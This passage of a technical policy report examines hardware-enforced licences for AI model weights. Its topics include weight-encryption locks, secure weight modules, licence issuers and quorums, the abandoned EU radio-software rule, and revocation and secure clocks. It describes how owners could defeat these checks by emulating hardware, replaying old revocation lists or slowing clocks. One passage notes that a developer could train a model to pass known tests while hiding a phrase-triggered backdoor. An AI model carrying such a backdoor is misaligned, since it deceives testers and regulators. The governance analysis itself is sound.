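where *L*(*p*) is the model's error when a fraction *p* of its weights is zero. The first term keeps the error low at the authorised level, *p*₁. The second pushes the error at an unauthorised level, *p*₂, towards a high value, ε, and λ sets how much this matters. In one test, a small image classifier was right 93% of the time at the authorised level but only 10% of the time with a quarter of its weights pruned, no better than guessing among ten categories.

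An attacker can get around this protection by imitating the authorised hardware in software. Doing so roughly halved the speed of a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, which would inconvenience a business but probably not stop a criminal. Retraining also restored most of the accuracy in some cases, and sometimes adding random noise to the weights was enough.

A hard lock encrypts or scrambles the weights with a key derived from a measurement of the chip. The test model's accuracy stayed at its original 95.4% with the right measurement but fell to 10% with a wrong one. Unlocking happens only when the model loads, and it took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on the method.

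The strength of the encryption depends on how hard the hardware measurement is to guess. One version counts the clock cycles a GPU needs to add numbers repeatedly. This gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities. At 0.3 seconds per guess, a single processor core could try them all in under four days. Another version uses the random state of the chip's memory cells when it powers on, which gives more than 256 bits and is infeasible to guess.

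Clifford and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the authorised hardware. That assumption fails for a lock based on a commercial GPU model, because anyone who can rent that GPU can take the measurement. The clock count didn't even distinguish the RTX 3090 from the RTX A6000, two products built on the same chip. A lock based on memory cells can be specific to one chip, but the example fleet would then need five million differently encrypted copies of the model, or at least of its key. Attestation is a more convenient way to restrict the model to approved chips, because the same key can be sent to any chip that proves its identity. The researchers present their locks as a low-overhead addition to other protections, and say that none of the locks provides security on its own.

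### The secure weight module

A more ambitious approach, the "secure weight module", would put the whole model inside a sealed device. Gekker and colleagues drew up a research agenda with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. It ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth.

Today's confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would store the weights and do all computation on them inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and let outside users call only a few functions, such as answering a prompt. The weights would go into memory that the module can write only once, connected by fixed pathways to a separate area for inputs and outputs. An independent monitor would raise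 an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected.

This would also suit a weight licence. On an ordinary accelerator, an operator can disguise weights as input data, but a module that reads weights only from the write-once area would make that much harder. The module could hash the weights as they enter and seal the area only if the hash matches a licence.

The module doesn't exist yet, and Gekker and colleagues expect it to be several years from production. They suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. Existing security modules, such as Thales's, protect much simpler chips than a GPU.

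An attacker could use the answers from even a perfect module to train a distilled model, which a licence for the original wouldn't cover. The module could return less detailed outputs, add noise or check for suspicious patterns of questions, but the agenda treats distillation as an open problem.

### Models built into silicon

Taalas, the Toronto company that fixes a single model's weights in silicon, named its first test chip HC1. The chip ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model with eight billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas and planned to combine the company's technology with its own GPUs.

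Such a chip in effect enforces the strictest possible weight licence without cryptography. But it doesn't confine the model to the chip, because anyone can still download Llama 3.1 8B and run it elsewhere. If Taalas built a secret model into silicon, buyers would have no file to copy, although a well-equipped laboratory might still read the weights from the circuits.

*AI inference cast in silicon*, from heise online, reports that users can fine-tune HC1 with LoRA adapters, so a regulator worried about fine-tuning would still need the chip to check the adapters.

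Large models need many chips. HC1 is almost as big as an H100, and Taalas says it needs 30 chips for DeepSeek's R1, according to Zuhair's *This New AI Chipmaker Taalas Hard Wires AI Models Into Silicon*. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at the same density the 1 TiB model would take about 50 chips, assuming one byte per parameter. Each new version would need new chips, and if a regulator withdrew its approval, the old ones would be scrap. This might be acceptable for a model that a company plans to serve unchanged for years.

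### Weights that are already public

Encryption can't restrict the use of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, because people already have readable copies. The same is true of a secret model once a thief publishes it. GLM-5.3's developer could encrypt the next version, but a model that users can't inspect or modify is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

A weight licence could still have some effect in these cases, because a chip with a working check would not run the model, no matter how the chip's owner obtained it. This is the main reason to consider weight licences. For a model whose weights are still secret, encryption is more practical, because most of the technology already exists and developers want to use it.

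### Combining the two

A developer could use both mechanisms for the 1 TiB model:

1. The issuer reviews the readable weights and signs a licence containing the root of their hash tree.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, and tells its key server to release the key only to chips that prove they have a working licence check.
3. The chip receives the key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and hashes them.
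4. If the root matches the licence, the chip locks that memory and runs the model.

The licence should contain the hash of the unencrypted weights, not of the encrypted file. The developer can then change the encryption key without a new licence, and chips can still match the model to its licence if an unencrypted copy leaks.

The hash check detects tampering, which encryption doesn't always do. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for small devices that decrypts weights as they enter the chip. An attacker who can write to the device's memory could flip bits in the encrypted weights and corrupt the model undetected. The proposed remedy is a hash tree whose root stays in a protected part of the chip, which would stop loading if a block didn't match. If the root came from a signed licence, this would be close to the combined design.

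A weaker combination could work on today's hardware. When a developer replaces a model file or its key, the details that govern key release also change, and NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires someone to register the new ones. The key server could require a valid weight licence at that point. This would help an honest developer show that it follows the rules, but it would not stop a dishonest one from running the unencrypted weights without the key server.

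With the full combination, what happens would depend on both the copy and the chip:

| Copy of the model | Chip with a licence check | Older chip |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Runs if the chip gets the key and the licence covers it | Doesn't run, because it gets no key |
| Readable, with a licence | Runs only on the licensed fleet | Runs |
| Readable, without a licence | Doesn't run | Runs |

Encryption prevents older chips that lack the certificate check from running the weights, but only until a readable copy leaks. The drawback is that the customer depends on two outside parties. The bank couldn't restart its model if the developer's key server refused to release the key, or if the issuer let the licence expire.

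## Who could issue licences, and the European radio law that was abandoned

Everyone who runs a licensed model depends on the issuer, so it matters who the issuer is and what it claims to know. For the 1 TiB model, a signed licence could make any of these statements:

- The files with this hash are the ones the developer submitted.
- The model with this hash passed a particular test, such as scoring below 20% on version 3 of an exam on biological weapons.
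- The model with this hash is safe.

The chip accepts any of these licences, whether the issuer spent six months testing the model or signed without opening the files. A valid signature proves only that the issuer made the statement, as is already true of the signatures developers put on their models.

An issuer can easily support the statement about the files by computing their hash and confirming who sent them. A test result takes more work to support, but another laboratory can repeat the test. Exact hashes suit test results because each result then applies only to the weights the laboratory tested. The issuer would also have to publish how it ran the test, since a model that refuses a dangerous question may answer it when somebody rephrases it.

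There is no agreed test for showing that a model is safe. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, had a similar problem when it looked for ways to keep malicious software off radios. According to ETSI's *Reconfigurable Radio Systems (RRS); Security requirements for reconfigurable radios* (2018), fixed tests cannot do this, because an attacker will write malicious code that passes them. Feeding the software random inputs isn't always a valid test either. ETSI concluded that a clearly identifiable party should be liable for the software.

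A dishonest AI developer could do much the same by training a model to pass a known test while hiding a backdoor that responds to a phrase no tester would try. If liability is the best remedy available, the signature is mainly useful for identifying whom to sue. A lawsuit might work against a company with assets in the issuer's country, but not against an anonymous group that posts weights online.

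### Certifying only that the weights are unaltered

The LessWrong post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes certifying only a model's integrity, so the issuer never has to judge whether the model is safe. The issuer doesn't need to see the weights either, because the hash and the developer's signature are enough.

But the issuer still has to decide whose models count as originals. If somebody removes the safeguards from GLM-5.3 and publishes the result under a new name, the new files are exactly as their publisher released them, so they pass any integrity check. To exclude them, the issuer needs either a list of trusted developers or a rule that a fine-tune never counts as an original. The list gives the issuer much of the power that the proposal seemed to avoid, because a new company can't run its first model until the issuer adds the company to the list.

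A rule against fine-tunes would burden people who adapt models for ordinary purposes. A hospital might train an open-weight model on its own records to draft discharge letters. Training changes the weights, so the original licence wouldn't cover the new model. The hospital could apply for another licence, but the issuer would have to test the model, and the hospital might have to hand over weights that have memorised details about its patients.

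The number of applications could be a problem too. If people submitted 100,000 fine-tunes a year and each took one working day to review, the issuer would need about 450 reviewers. Most of them would spend their time reviewing changes such as a different tone of voice or better knowledge of tax law. The post's exemption for less powerful models would reduce the work, but the hospital may well want to adapt a powerful one.

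### Article 3(3)(i)

The closest legal precedent is Article 3(3)(i) of the EU's 2014 Radio Equipment Directive, which would have required certain radio devices to load software only if someone had shown that the device and software together complied with the law. A weight licence would similarly restrict which model weights a chip could run.

The directive has applied since June 2016 and covers almost everything that sends or receives radio signals, including phones, laptops, routers and fitness trackers. Before going on sale, a device must be safe, avoid disturbing other equipment and use the radio spectrum efficiently. According to the European Commission, the directive doesn't apply again when an owner installs new software for personal use. This matters more now that software performs functions that used to be fixed in hardware, such as filtering and mixing signals.

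The Commission argued for the rule on the grounds that new software can undo the compliance a manufacturer demonstrated before the sale. It can switch off a fan or make a device draw more power, which may be dangerous. It can also raise the transmitting power or use frequencies that require a licence. For example, a Wi-Fi router has to avoid channels that a nearby weather radar is using, and replacement software could use them anyway. In a phone, new software might interfere with emergency calls. In each case, the harm can fall on people who did not choose the software.

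Some engineers also hoped that certification would make it easier to change a radio after its sale. In *Digital and dynamic certification*, Mueck, Haustein and Bender (2011) proposed ways to update a device's certificates when new software lets it use another kind of network. ETSI's *Software Radio Reconfiguration* gives the example of a car, whose communication system could stay useful and receive security fixes for as long as the car lasts. If the law offers no way to approve such changes, a cautious manufacturer may prevent them.

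Article 3(3)(i) had no effect until the Commission adopted a further regulation, called a delegated act, specifying which classes of device it covered. The same was true of Article 4, a milder provision that would only require makers of devices and software to provide information about which combinations complied.

### How ETSI's radios would check software

ETSI designed a system that could have put the article into practice. Its software packages are called radio applications, and one of them might let a phone use a different kind of mobile network. An application would reach a device as follows:

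1. The developer signs the application. The package includes a copy of the device's declaration of conformity, the document that states that the device complies with the law.
2. The device's manufacturer countersigns the application to vouch for how it operates on that hardware.
3. The contact for the declaration of conformity, who is liable to the authorities, adds another countersignature.
4. The device verifies the source and integrity of the package, and discards it if either check fails.
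5. The device looks for the application in its configuration policy. If the application is on the list, the device permits it. Otherwise, it denies it.

In ETSI's design, the signers take responsibility for different things. A weight licence could likewise carry separate signatures from the developer for the files, a laboratory for a test result, and whoever accepts liability. If a model later caused harm, the signatures would help to show who had made a false statement. Under the ETSI design, regulators inspect devices before they go on sale and while they are in use, but don't sign the application.

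ETSI divides devices into three security tiers, and the simplest devices don't need a configuration policy:

| Tier | What the device must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Verify signatures on applications |
| 2 | Also sign and timestamp records of what it installs, store them securely, and enforce the configuration policy |
| 3 | Also prove its configuration to a remote party, accept remote configuration commands, and allow authority over it to pass to another organisation |

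An accelerator with a licence check would have to be at least tier 2, because it has to refuse unlicensed models. It would need some tier 3 features if a regulator wanted to confirm remotely that the check was working. ETSI doesn't think a remote party can establish that a device has a hardware root of trust just by querying it, so the manufacturer also has to vouch for that.

An organisation proves its role with a certificate that includes the role as an attribute. For example, a market surveillance authority, which checks that products on sale are legal, has a certificate with the attribute RRS_MARKET_SURVEILLANCE. The device stores the key of whoever vouches for each role, so it doesn't need a list of every authority in Europe.

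The market surveillance authority can ask a tier 3 device for evidence that it complies with the law, while the authority that deals with interference can ask which applications are active. A network operator can check for a certain version of an application before letting the device connect. The device responds using direct anonymous attestation, which proves that it is genuine without revealing which device it is. A regulator of AI chips would probably want to identify the chip, because a weight licence may cover only one fleet.

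Part of ETSI's policy check would be risky to copy. The policy language ETSI describes has four possible answers: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate. ETSI wants devices to give only "permit" or "deny". But one of the rules it accepts for reaching an answer is "permit unless deny", under which a device could run an application that its policy doesn't cover. A profile for weight licences should accept only "deny unless permit".

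In ETSI's threat analysis, digital signatures reduced the number of critical risks from six to zero. ETSI expected a medium cost to implement them, partly because not everyone in the chain of signatures was ready to adopt them. This was an engineering assessment and did not cover how often these risks had harmed anyone.

### The objections and the outcome

The free software movement led the opposition. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) had worked on the issue since 2015 and set out its objections in *EU Radio Lockdown Directive*.

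One objection was legal. The FSFE commissioned a study from the lawyer Till Jaeger, who found the article incompatible with version 3 of the GPL, a popular free software licence, and with two related licences. Version 3 requires companies that sell consumer devices containing GPL software to give buyers what they need to install modified versions. Under Article 3(3)(i), the manufacturer would have had to block versions that nobody had certified, and would therefore have lost its right to distribute the software. Jaeger thought that older versions of the licences probably had the same problem.

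The FSFE also expected the rule to favour large companies. A small router maker can't afford to certify every version of every free operating system, while a large one may welcome a reason to forbid them all. If a manufacturer stopped providing updates, owners could no longer install safer software and might have to throw the device away. Community networks such as Freifunk depend on being able to install their own software on ordinary routers to provide internet access.

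Industry had different complaints. In *On the Call for Evidence* (2025), the German digital industry association Bitkom argued that most manufacturers already took measures to keep their devices compliant. It thought that new software had made only a few devices break the rules, and asked the Commission to quantify the problem and define "software" before going further. If a rule proved necessary, Bitkom wanted it to cover only a niche of high-risk products. In *Upload of software on radio equipment* (2019), Eurosmart feared that manufacturers would bear all the liability for insecure software that users installed. It suggested that a third party could evaluate the product before and after the change.

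Radio amateurs, who build and modify transmitters as a hobby, objected for another reason. Regulators license them individually, with limits on frequency and power. Their international union, IARU Region 1, argued in *EC Call for Evidence* (2026) that these licences already reduce the risk of interference, and that the rule might treat amateur equipment like a commercial product.

The European Commission took a long time to decide. Its 2021 *Impact assessment supporting study relating to reconfigurable radio systems* presented evidence of problems and assessed several possible rules. In April 2025 the Commission asked for evidence again. It said in *Activation of EU rules on radio equipment for reconfigurable radio systems* (2025) that it expected to have a delegated regulation by the second quarter of 2026.

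In January 2026 the Commission decided to abandon the provision. FSFE's *Victory after a decade preventing Radio Lockdown* reports that the Commission had published another impact assessment in December 2025, which compared five options and recommended voluntary guidance. The assessment found that the risks "remain theoretical and have not materialised in a systemic manner", and that activating the provision would severely harm free software, innovation and users' rights and impose prohibitive costs on small and medium-sized firms.

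The FSFE campaigned for the outcome and presents it as a victory, so it is not a neutral source on this. But Bitkom had also doubted that there were many cases of harm, and its members include large manufacturers with little reason to share the FSFE's views on free software.

### Which reasons apply to model weights

The lack of evidence of harm was probably the strongest objection to the radio rule, but it is a weaker objection to a weight licence. Anthropic has already found criminals and spies using its closed models, and the best open-weight models are only months behind on hacking tasks. The possible damage is also greater than a dropped call or a disturbed radar. Even so, anyone who wants to restrict every new accelerator should be able to show how much of the harm comes from open-weight or stolen models, which is difficult because nobody monitors most users of those models.

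Checking in advance is more valuable for AI models than for radios, because illegal radio signals are easier to deal with after the fact. An inspector with an antenna can find a transmitter that causes interference, but could not detect from the street that a model in a private data centre is helping someone write malware.

Radio regulators, however, know what to check. Transmitting power and frequency are physical quantities, and the European Commission counts more than 140 harmonised standards for the efficient use of the spectrum alone. A laboratory could test the main requirements of the rule that the Commission abandoned. A licence certifying a model's safety would have to start without any such standard.

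Approving a model would be simpler in one respect than approving radio software, which might be legal on one device and illegal on another with a stronger amplifier. That is why the article referred to combinations of software and device. A model gives nearly the same answers on any chip that can run it, so one approval could serve every manufacturer. But one refusal could also keep the model off every new chip in the world. No radio manufacturer would have had that much power over software for other companies' devices.

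The conflict with free software licences mostly disappears for data-centre accelerators. The GPL's requirement to let buyers install modified software covers consumer products, and these accelerators aren't consumer products. Developers release many open-weight models under permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, that have no terms about locked hardware. The conflict could return if gaming cards also had the check, because their drivers and firmware might contain GPL software.

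The radio law would have required small router makers to certify every operating system. With AI chips, the cost to small firms would fall on those that adapt models. Few companies design advanced AI chips, and they could afford to add a licence check. Bitkom's argument that manufacturers already prevent the problem doesn't apply here, because no accelerator on sale appears to check which weights it runs.

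The FSFE's warning about gatekeepers is more serious for AI chips than for routers. People can buy another brand of router if theirs rejects new software, but there are few other suppliers of accelerators, and a law would probably bind them all. Blocking a model also restricts what people can read and write, in a way that blocking router software doesn't. A government that denies a massacre could use the certificate check to suppress a model that answers questions about it.

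The radio amateurs' argument suggests an exception in which a regulator licenses some operators instead of their models. For example, it could put a vetted research laboratory's chips into a group that may run any weights. Just as amateurs pass an exam and accept limits on transmitting power, the laboratory might accept inspections and a limit on its number of chips. Safety researchers could then study altered models without a new licence for each one. However, a dishonest laboratory could sell access to a dangerous model, which could do more harm than the local interference caused by an amateur who breaks the rules.

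### One issuer, several issuers or a quorum

Somebody would have to hold the key that chips trust. ETSI considered two options for its radios. One was to create a new authority, like the one for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours at the wheel. The EU put the tachograph authority in the Commission's own research centre. ETSI expected that a new authority might take a long time to set up. The other option was to choose an existing participant, perhaps a shared application store, but ETSI saw no easy way to show which participant it should be in an open market. If a single manufacturer managed the whole system, that manufacturer would be the natural choice.

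The chip maker could issue weight licences for its own chips. It already signs the firmware, so customers wouldn't have to trust anyone new. But a company such as NVIDIA, which publishes models itself, could delay a competitor's licence or favour models that run badly on rival chips. A government agency's interests would be less commercial and more political. An independent laboratory might depend on fees from the developers whose models it tests.

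Whoever issues licences can abuse the position by approving a model that it should refuse or by refusing one that it should approve. Sharing the power among several issuers changes how many of them have to misbehave:

| Arrangement | Issuers needed to approve | Issuers needed to block | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer | 1 | 1 | Favours its friends and blocks rivals or critics |
| Any one of seven | 1 | 7 | Developers go to the most lenient issuer |
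| Five of seven | 5 | 3 | Three members block models to win concessions |

Suppose that each issuer has a 2% chance per year of licensing a dangerous model because somebody steals its key or bribes its staff. If any one of seven issuers can license a model, the chance that at least one fails in this way in a given year is 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13%. If five of the seven have to agree, the chance that at least five fail in the same year is about one in 15 million.

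If each of seven independent issuers has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a harmless model, all seven would refuse it only once in ten million cases. Under the five-of-seven rule, three refusals are enough to block the model, which happens about 2.6% of the time. With these numbers, the quorum does better than a single issuer on both measures.

The calculation assumes that the issuers fail independently, but they probably wouldn't. Seven agencies might use the same security hardware, rely on the same laboratory or answer to allied governments. If five came from one alliance, they could license whatever they liked without the other two's consent. The choice of members therefore matters more than the exact number of votes required. The United States and China would each be unlikely to accept a quorum that the other controlled.

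Several independent issuers would make political censorship harder, because a developer that one issuer turned away could try another. But if issuers charged fees, they would compete for customers, and one that approved models in a day would attract more applicants than one that took three months. A criminal would need approval from only the least strict issuer. The chip maker or the government could also still control the system by choosing which issuers' keys go into the chips.

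A quorum can issue an attribute certificate even though the certificate has room for only one signature. With a threshold signature scheme, each of the seven members holds a share of a private key, and any five can produce an ordinary signature together without reconstructing the key. The chip can check this signature with one public key, as if it came from a single issuer. But the signature doesn't show which five members took part, so they would have to publish that separately. Alternatively, the chip could require five separate licences, which would identify the signers but make the firmware more complicated.

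None of these arrangements makes a wrongful refusal easy to detect. A bad approval leaves a signed certificate that anyone can examine, but an issuer can block a model by leaving the application unanswered. It would help if a law or a court required a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. An issuer could also publish every application and its outcome, as Sigstore's log does for signatures, although a developer with a secret model might object.

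### The law in December 2026

No law in force or pending bill appears to require chips to restrict which models they run. The bills closest to passing in the United States concern where chips go. According to Newsroom America, the Chip Security Act as drafted would have companies track advanced chips through facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. A trustworthy location signal needs a protected key and firmware that the owner can't alter, which are some of the components a chip would also need to restrict which models it runs.

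In November 2026, lawmakers were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. The most important is the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop American companies from selling chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It would not restrict what buyers can do with their chips.

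Governments have started to review some models before release. According to *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, Anthropic suspended public access to its Fable and Mythos models and restored it after the White House evaluated them. The post describes such reviews as recent and applied so far to closed models from American companies. It doesn't cite a law that requires them. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China and don't go through this process.

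A weight licence could record the decision from a review of this kind. The licence would add little for closed models, because the government can deal directly with the company that runs the servers. It would matter more for open-weight models, which the government could evaluate without the developer's cooperation, since anyone can download the files.

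## Expiry and withdrawal of a licence

A licence can turn out to be a mistake after the issuer signs it. Suppose the 1 TiB model passes its tests in 2026, and in February 2027 researchers find a way to make it reliably help design a pathogen. Only this licence has to end, because nobody has stolen the issuer's key and the issuer's other licences are still sound. But five million chips can already use the licence, and the issuer can't take back the copies. The issuer can let the licence run out or publish a notice that it is no longer valid, and RFC 5755 has a scheme for each option.

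### Licences that only expire

The noRevAvail extension puts the specimen licence under the "never revoke" scheme. The verifier checks the licence's dates and doesn't look for other information about its status. The issuer withdraws the licence by not renewing it. Farrell and colleagues consider the scheme suitable for certificates that expire before an issuer could distribute a revocation notice.

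Websites are moving towards shorter-lived certificates. ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, admits in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* that revoking website certificates "doesn't work very well". Its six-day certificates don't include an address for checking revocation. Most Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, but industry rules will limit website certificates to 47 days from March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

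The specimen's three-month validity period is probably too long for this scheme. Housley (2024) warns in *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates* that a certificate with this extension gives attackers an opportunity if its validity period isn't short enough. If an authority uses the extension wrongly, the only remedy is to revoke the authority itself. For weight licences, stopping one model would then mean ending every licence its issuer had signed.

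### How long a licence should last

Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and the issuer replaces it on the day it expires. If the issuer decides at a random moment to stop renewing it, the model stays licensed for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. One licence shared by the whole fleet needs about 12 renewals a year. Separate licences for five million chips need about 61 million renewals a year, or about two per second.

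In practice, operators would renew early so that a brief fault doesn't stop their chips. Certbot, a popular program for renewing website certificates, does so when a third of the lifetime is left, or half if the lifetime is under ten days, according to Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*. Early renewal makes withdrawal slower. If a licence lasts *T* days and the operator renews it with *m* days left, a withdrawn model stays licensed for between *m* and *T* days, or (*T* + *m*)/2 on average. Each chip needs 365/(*T* − *m*) renewals a year. With Certbot's rule, the example fleet would have these options:

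| Licence length | Average time to withdraw | Longest time to withdraw | Issuer outage that every chip survives | Renewals per year with separate licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 60 days | 90 days | 30 days | 30 million |
| 30 days | 20 days | 30 days | 10 days | 91 million |
| 6 days | 4.5 days | 6 days | 3 days | 608 million |
| 1 day | 18 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 3.7 billion |

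Even 3.7 billion renewals a year is only about 116 signatures per second, which a few servers could produce. The bigger problem is security, because an issuer that signs every second needs its key online, while one that signs once a month can keep it in a safe, disconnected from any network. Sharing one licence among many chips avoids this problem, but the issuer then can't withdraw it from a single stolen chip.

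Short licences also require the chip to check the date while the model is running. If it checks only when the weights load, a server that nobody restarts could keep running a withdrawn model for months.

### Licences that point to a list

Under the "pointer in AC" scheme (AC means attribute certificate), the licence contains an address where the verifier can check whether the issuer has withdrawn it. The address can lead to a revocation list, a signed and dated list of the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates. If the specimen used this scheme, the authority would withdraw it by adding its serial number, 1000427, to the list. The address can instead lead to a server that answers queries about one certificate at a time.

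A licence can't contain both noRevAvail and a pointer to status information. If it lacks noRevAvail, the issuer has implicitly promised to provide that information, and the verifier must check it. RFC 5755 recommends, but doesn't require, that verifiers support pointers. A verifier without that support must reject every certificate that lacks noRevAvail.

A chip with no network connection need not be limited to "never revoke" licences. Farrell and colleagues let a verifier get status information from any source, and a signed list is equally trustworthy whoever delivers it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which discusses licences for computing power, suggests that chips could check in either digitally or through "human-mediated workflows". In an isolated data centre, a technician could bring in the latest list on a USB stick every week.

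The technician could also bring twelve monthly licences at once, because RFC 5755 requires software to handle certificates that start in the future. The site could then run for a year without contacting the issuer, but the issuer could not stop the model during that year unless the chips also required fresh revocation lists.

A revocation list normally covers one issuer's certificates. If seven issuers have licensed the model, all seven have to withdraw their licences, along with any for its quantised copies. RFC 5755 lets a verifier reject certificates for extra reasons set in its configuration, so the new profile could add a list of banned hashes that overrides every licence. That would be faster, but whoever controls the list could then block any model, and having several issuers was meant to prevent this.

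### Replaying an old list

The chip's owner controls which lists reach it. Suppose list 40, from January, doesn't include the specimen, but list 41, from February, does. An owner who wants to keep running the model can go on presenting list 40. Its signature still verifies, because the issuer did sign it.

Once a chip has accepted a new list, a version counter prevents it from accepting an older one, just as rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling old firmware. The issuer numbers the lists in order and signs each list together with its number. The chip stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any list with a lower one.

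The lists need their own increasing numbers because RFC 5755 doesn't require certificates' serial numbers to increase over time. The counter that stores the latest number also has to keep its value when the chip loses power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest flash memory, but warn that an attacker might spoil an update by cutting the power during it. The chip should therefore finish storing a new list's number before it starts using that list. Fuses are harder to reverse, but a new list every week would use up 260 of them in five years, and a chip may not have that many to spare.

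The counter doesn't help if the owner never shows list 41 to the chip. The issuer can deal with this by giving each list an expiry date and having chips refuse to run any model without a current list. If lists last 14 days, a withdrawn model can run for at most another 14 days, even if its licence lasts a year. The issuer could publish a new list every week, so that operators who miss one have at least a week to catch up. This would take about 52 signatures a year for the whole fleet, and the five million separate licences would need renewing only once a year.

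This is probably the best arrangement for a large fleet. It still depends on the chip knowing the date.

### A clock the owner can't set back

If the chip gets the time from the owner's server, the owner can reset the date to 15 January 2027 every morning, and the specimen licence will never expire. A subtler attack is to slow the clock. Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on digital clocks, call the two attacks "time travel" and "time warping". Someone who controls the system software can do either. Someone with physical access can also change a clock's speed by shining a laser on its quartz crystal.

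The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small component in many computers that protects keys and has its own clock, shows how difficult it is to enforce a licence's expiry date. TPM code published by Android rejects any new time earlier than the current one, so the owner can't turn the clock back. But according to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)*, the clock counts only the time the TPM has been powered on since someone last cleared it. An owner who switched the machine on for eight hours a day could make a 30-day licence last 90 days. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) reports that a TPM's owner can also make its clock run up to 32.5% slow, which would stretch 30 days to 44 even if the machine stayed on.

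Triad instead has protected programs on several machines give one another the time. The same analysis found flaws that let a false time on one machine spread to the others. *TriHaRd* (2025) presents a more resilient design and tests it with one malicious machine out of three. This design could help a cloud customer who worries about a single compromised server, but the owner of a data centre may control all three machines and the network between them.

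An accelerator would need a clock inside its own tamper protection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest one that constantly corrects for temperature and pressure, and that might erase the chip's keys if its sensors detect something abnormal. It would need a battery to keep time during shipping and storage. Petrie points out that AI chips probably have several hardware clocks already, so a chip could compare them to detect tampering. (Petrie's own compute licences avoid calendar dates by expiring after a set amount of work.)

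A chip can also do without a calendar by using a fresh random challenge, like Petrie's security blocks:

1. The chip generates a random number and starts a timer.
2. The owner's server passes the number to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a reply that contains the number, the licence's status and a time limit, such as 24 hours.
4. The chip verifies the reply and runs the model until the timer reaches the limit.

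As with those blocks, an old reply is useless. Delaying a new one doesn't help the owner either, because the timer has been running since step 1. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, uses the same subtraction to judge whether a device's report is recent. The owner can still try to slow the timer, but this can at most lengthen the day before the chip needs another reply. The main drawback is that every chip needs regular two-way contact with the issuer. Daily challenges for the example fleet would require about 58 replies per second, and the technician with the USB stick would have to make two trips.

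Broadcasting the time would reduce the traffic. IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026), a draft standard, describes a central source, the Epoch Bell, that sends signed "time ticks" for devices to use instead of their own clocks. One tick a day could serve all five million chips. However, an owner could withhold 30 ticks from a chip, then present them one by one after the issuer has withdrawn the model. If each tick allows a day of work, that chip gains 30 days.

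The three tools solve different parts of the problem. A counter puts lists in order but can't measure how much time has passed. A secure clock measures time without any contact, but it has to resist tampering by the owner for years. A challenge needs only a timer that works for a day, but the issuer has to reply. A chip could combine them by using a challenge to set its clock after each restart and a counter to store the clock's latest reading. An isolated site could then make contact every few weeks instead of every day.

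### When the issuer can't be reached

A chip will eventually need a new licence, list or reply and not receive one. A chip that then stops the model "fails closed", while one that keeps running it "fails open". CNAS proposes a fail-closed design for operating licences, in which a security module blocks the chip unless its licence is up to date.

If chips keep running when they can't reach the issuer (failing open), withdrawal is voluntary, because an owner can unplug the network cable. If they stop instead (failing closed), every customer depends on the issuer. For example, if a hospital used the 1 TiB model to flag urgent scans and an electricity company used it to predict demand, a cyberattack that kept the issuer offline for long enough would stop the model for both, and for every other user in the fleet. The issuer could cause the same harm by accidentally losing its signing key. Farrell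 and colleagues warn that it then couldn't renew certificates or publish their status, and they recommend a secure backup.

A 30-day licence with a ten-day grace period is in effect a 40-day licence, since a dishonest owner will use all 40 days. It's simpler to choose a licence length that allows for outages. If chips start renewing their 30-day licences when a third of the term remains, as Certbot does with web certificates, every chip can keep running through a ten-day outage.

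The effect depends on how the issuer has arranged the renewals. If the fleet shares one licence, all five million chips stop at once. If the chips have separate licences with evenly spread expiry dates, about 250,000 stop each day from the tenth day to the thirtieth. The hospital could make sure its own chips have different expiry dates, so that it loses capacity gradually.

With a revocation list, a chip could stop the model immediately if it receives a signed notice of withdrawal, but keep running it for 14 days if it receives nothing. This is an advantage over the "never revoke" scheme, under which a chip cannot distinguish a withdrawal from an outage. However, an owner who blocks the notice would still gain the 14 days.

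The hospital also needs a plan for a deliberate withdrawal, because it has done nothing wrong and its patients will still need their scans read. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip whose compute licence has expired could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. That would help the hospital, but a model that can design a pathogen is still dangerous when it runs slowly. A better fallback is an older, less capable model with its own licence. Losing a weight licence stops only the model it covers, so the hospital could switch to the older one within minutes if staff had tested it beforehand.

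The issuer could also give hospitals and utilities longer licences, or let their chips keep running models after a licence expires. Those chips would be the last able to run a withdrawn model, which would make them attractive to anyone who wanted to misuse that model.

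## Replacing the issuer's key in every device

The issuer can withdraw a bad licence by signing a revocation list, because chips can verify that the signature is the issuer's. Anyone who steals the issuer's private key can forge that signature, so after a theft the issuer must replace the trust anchor in every chip that accepts signatures made with the stolen key.

### Why a stolen key is worse than a bad licence

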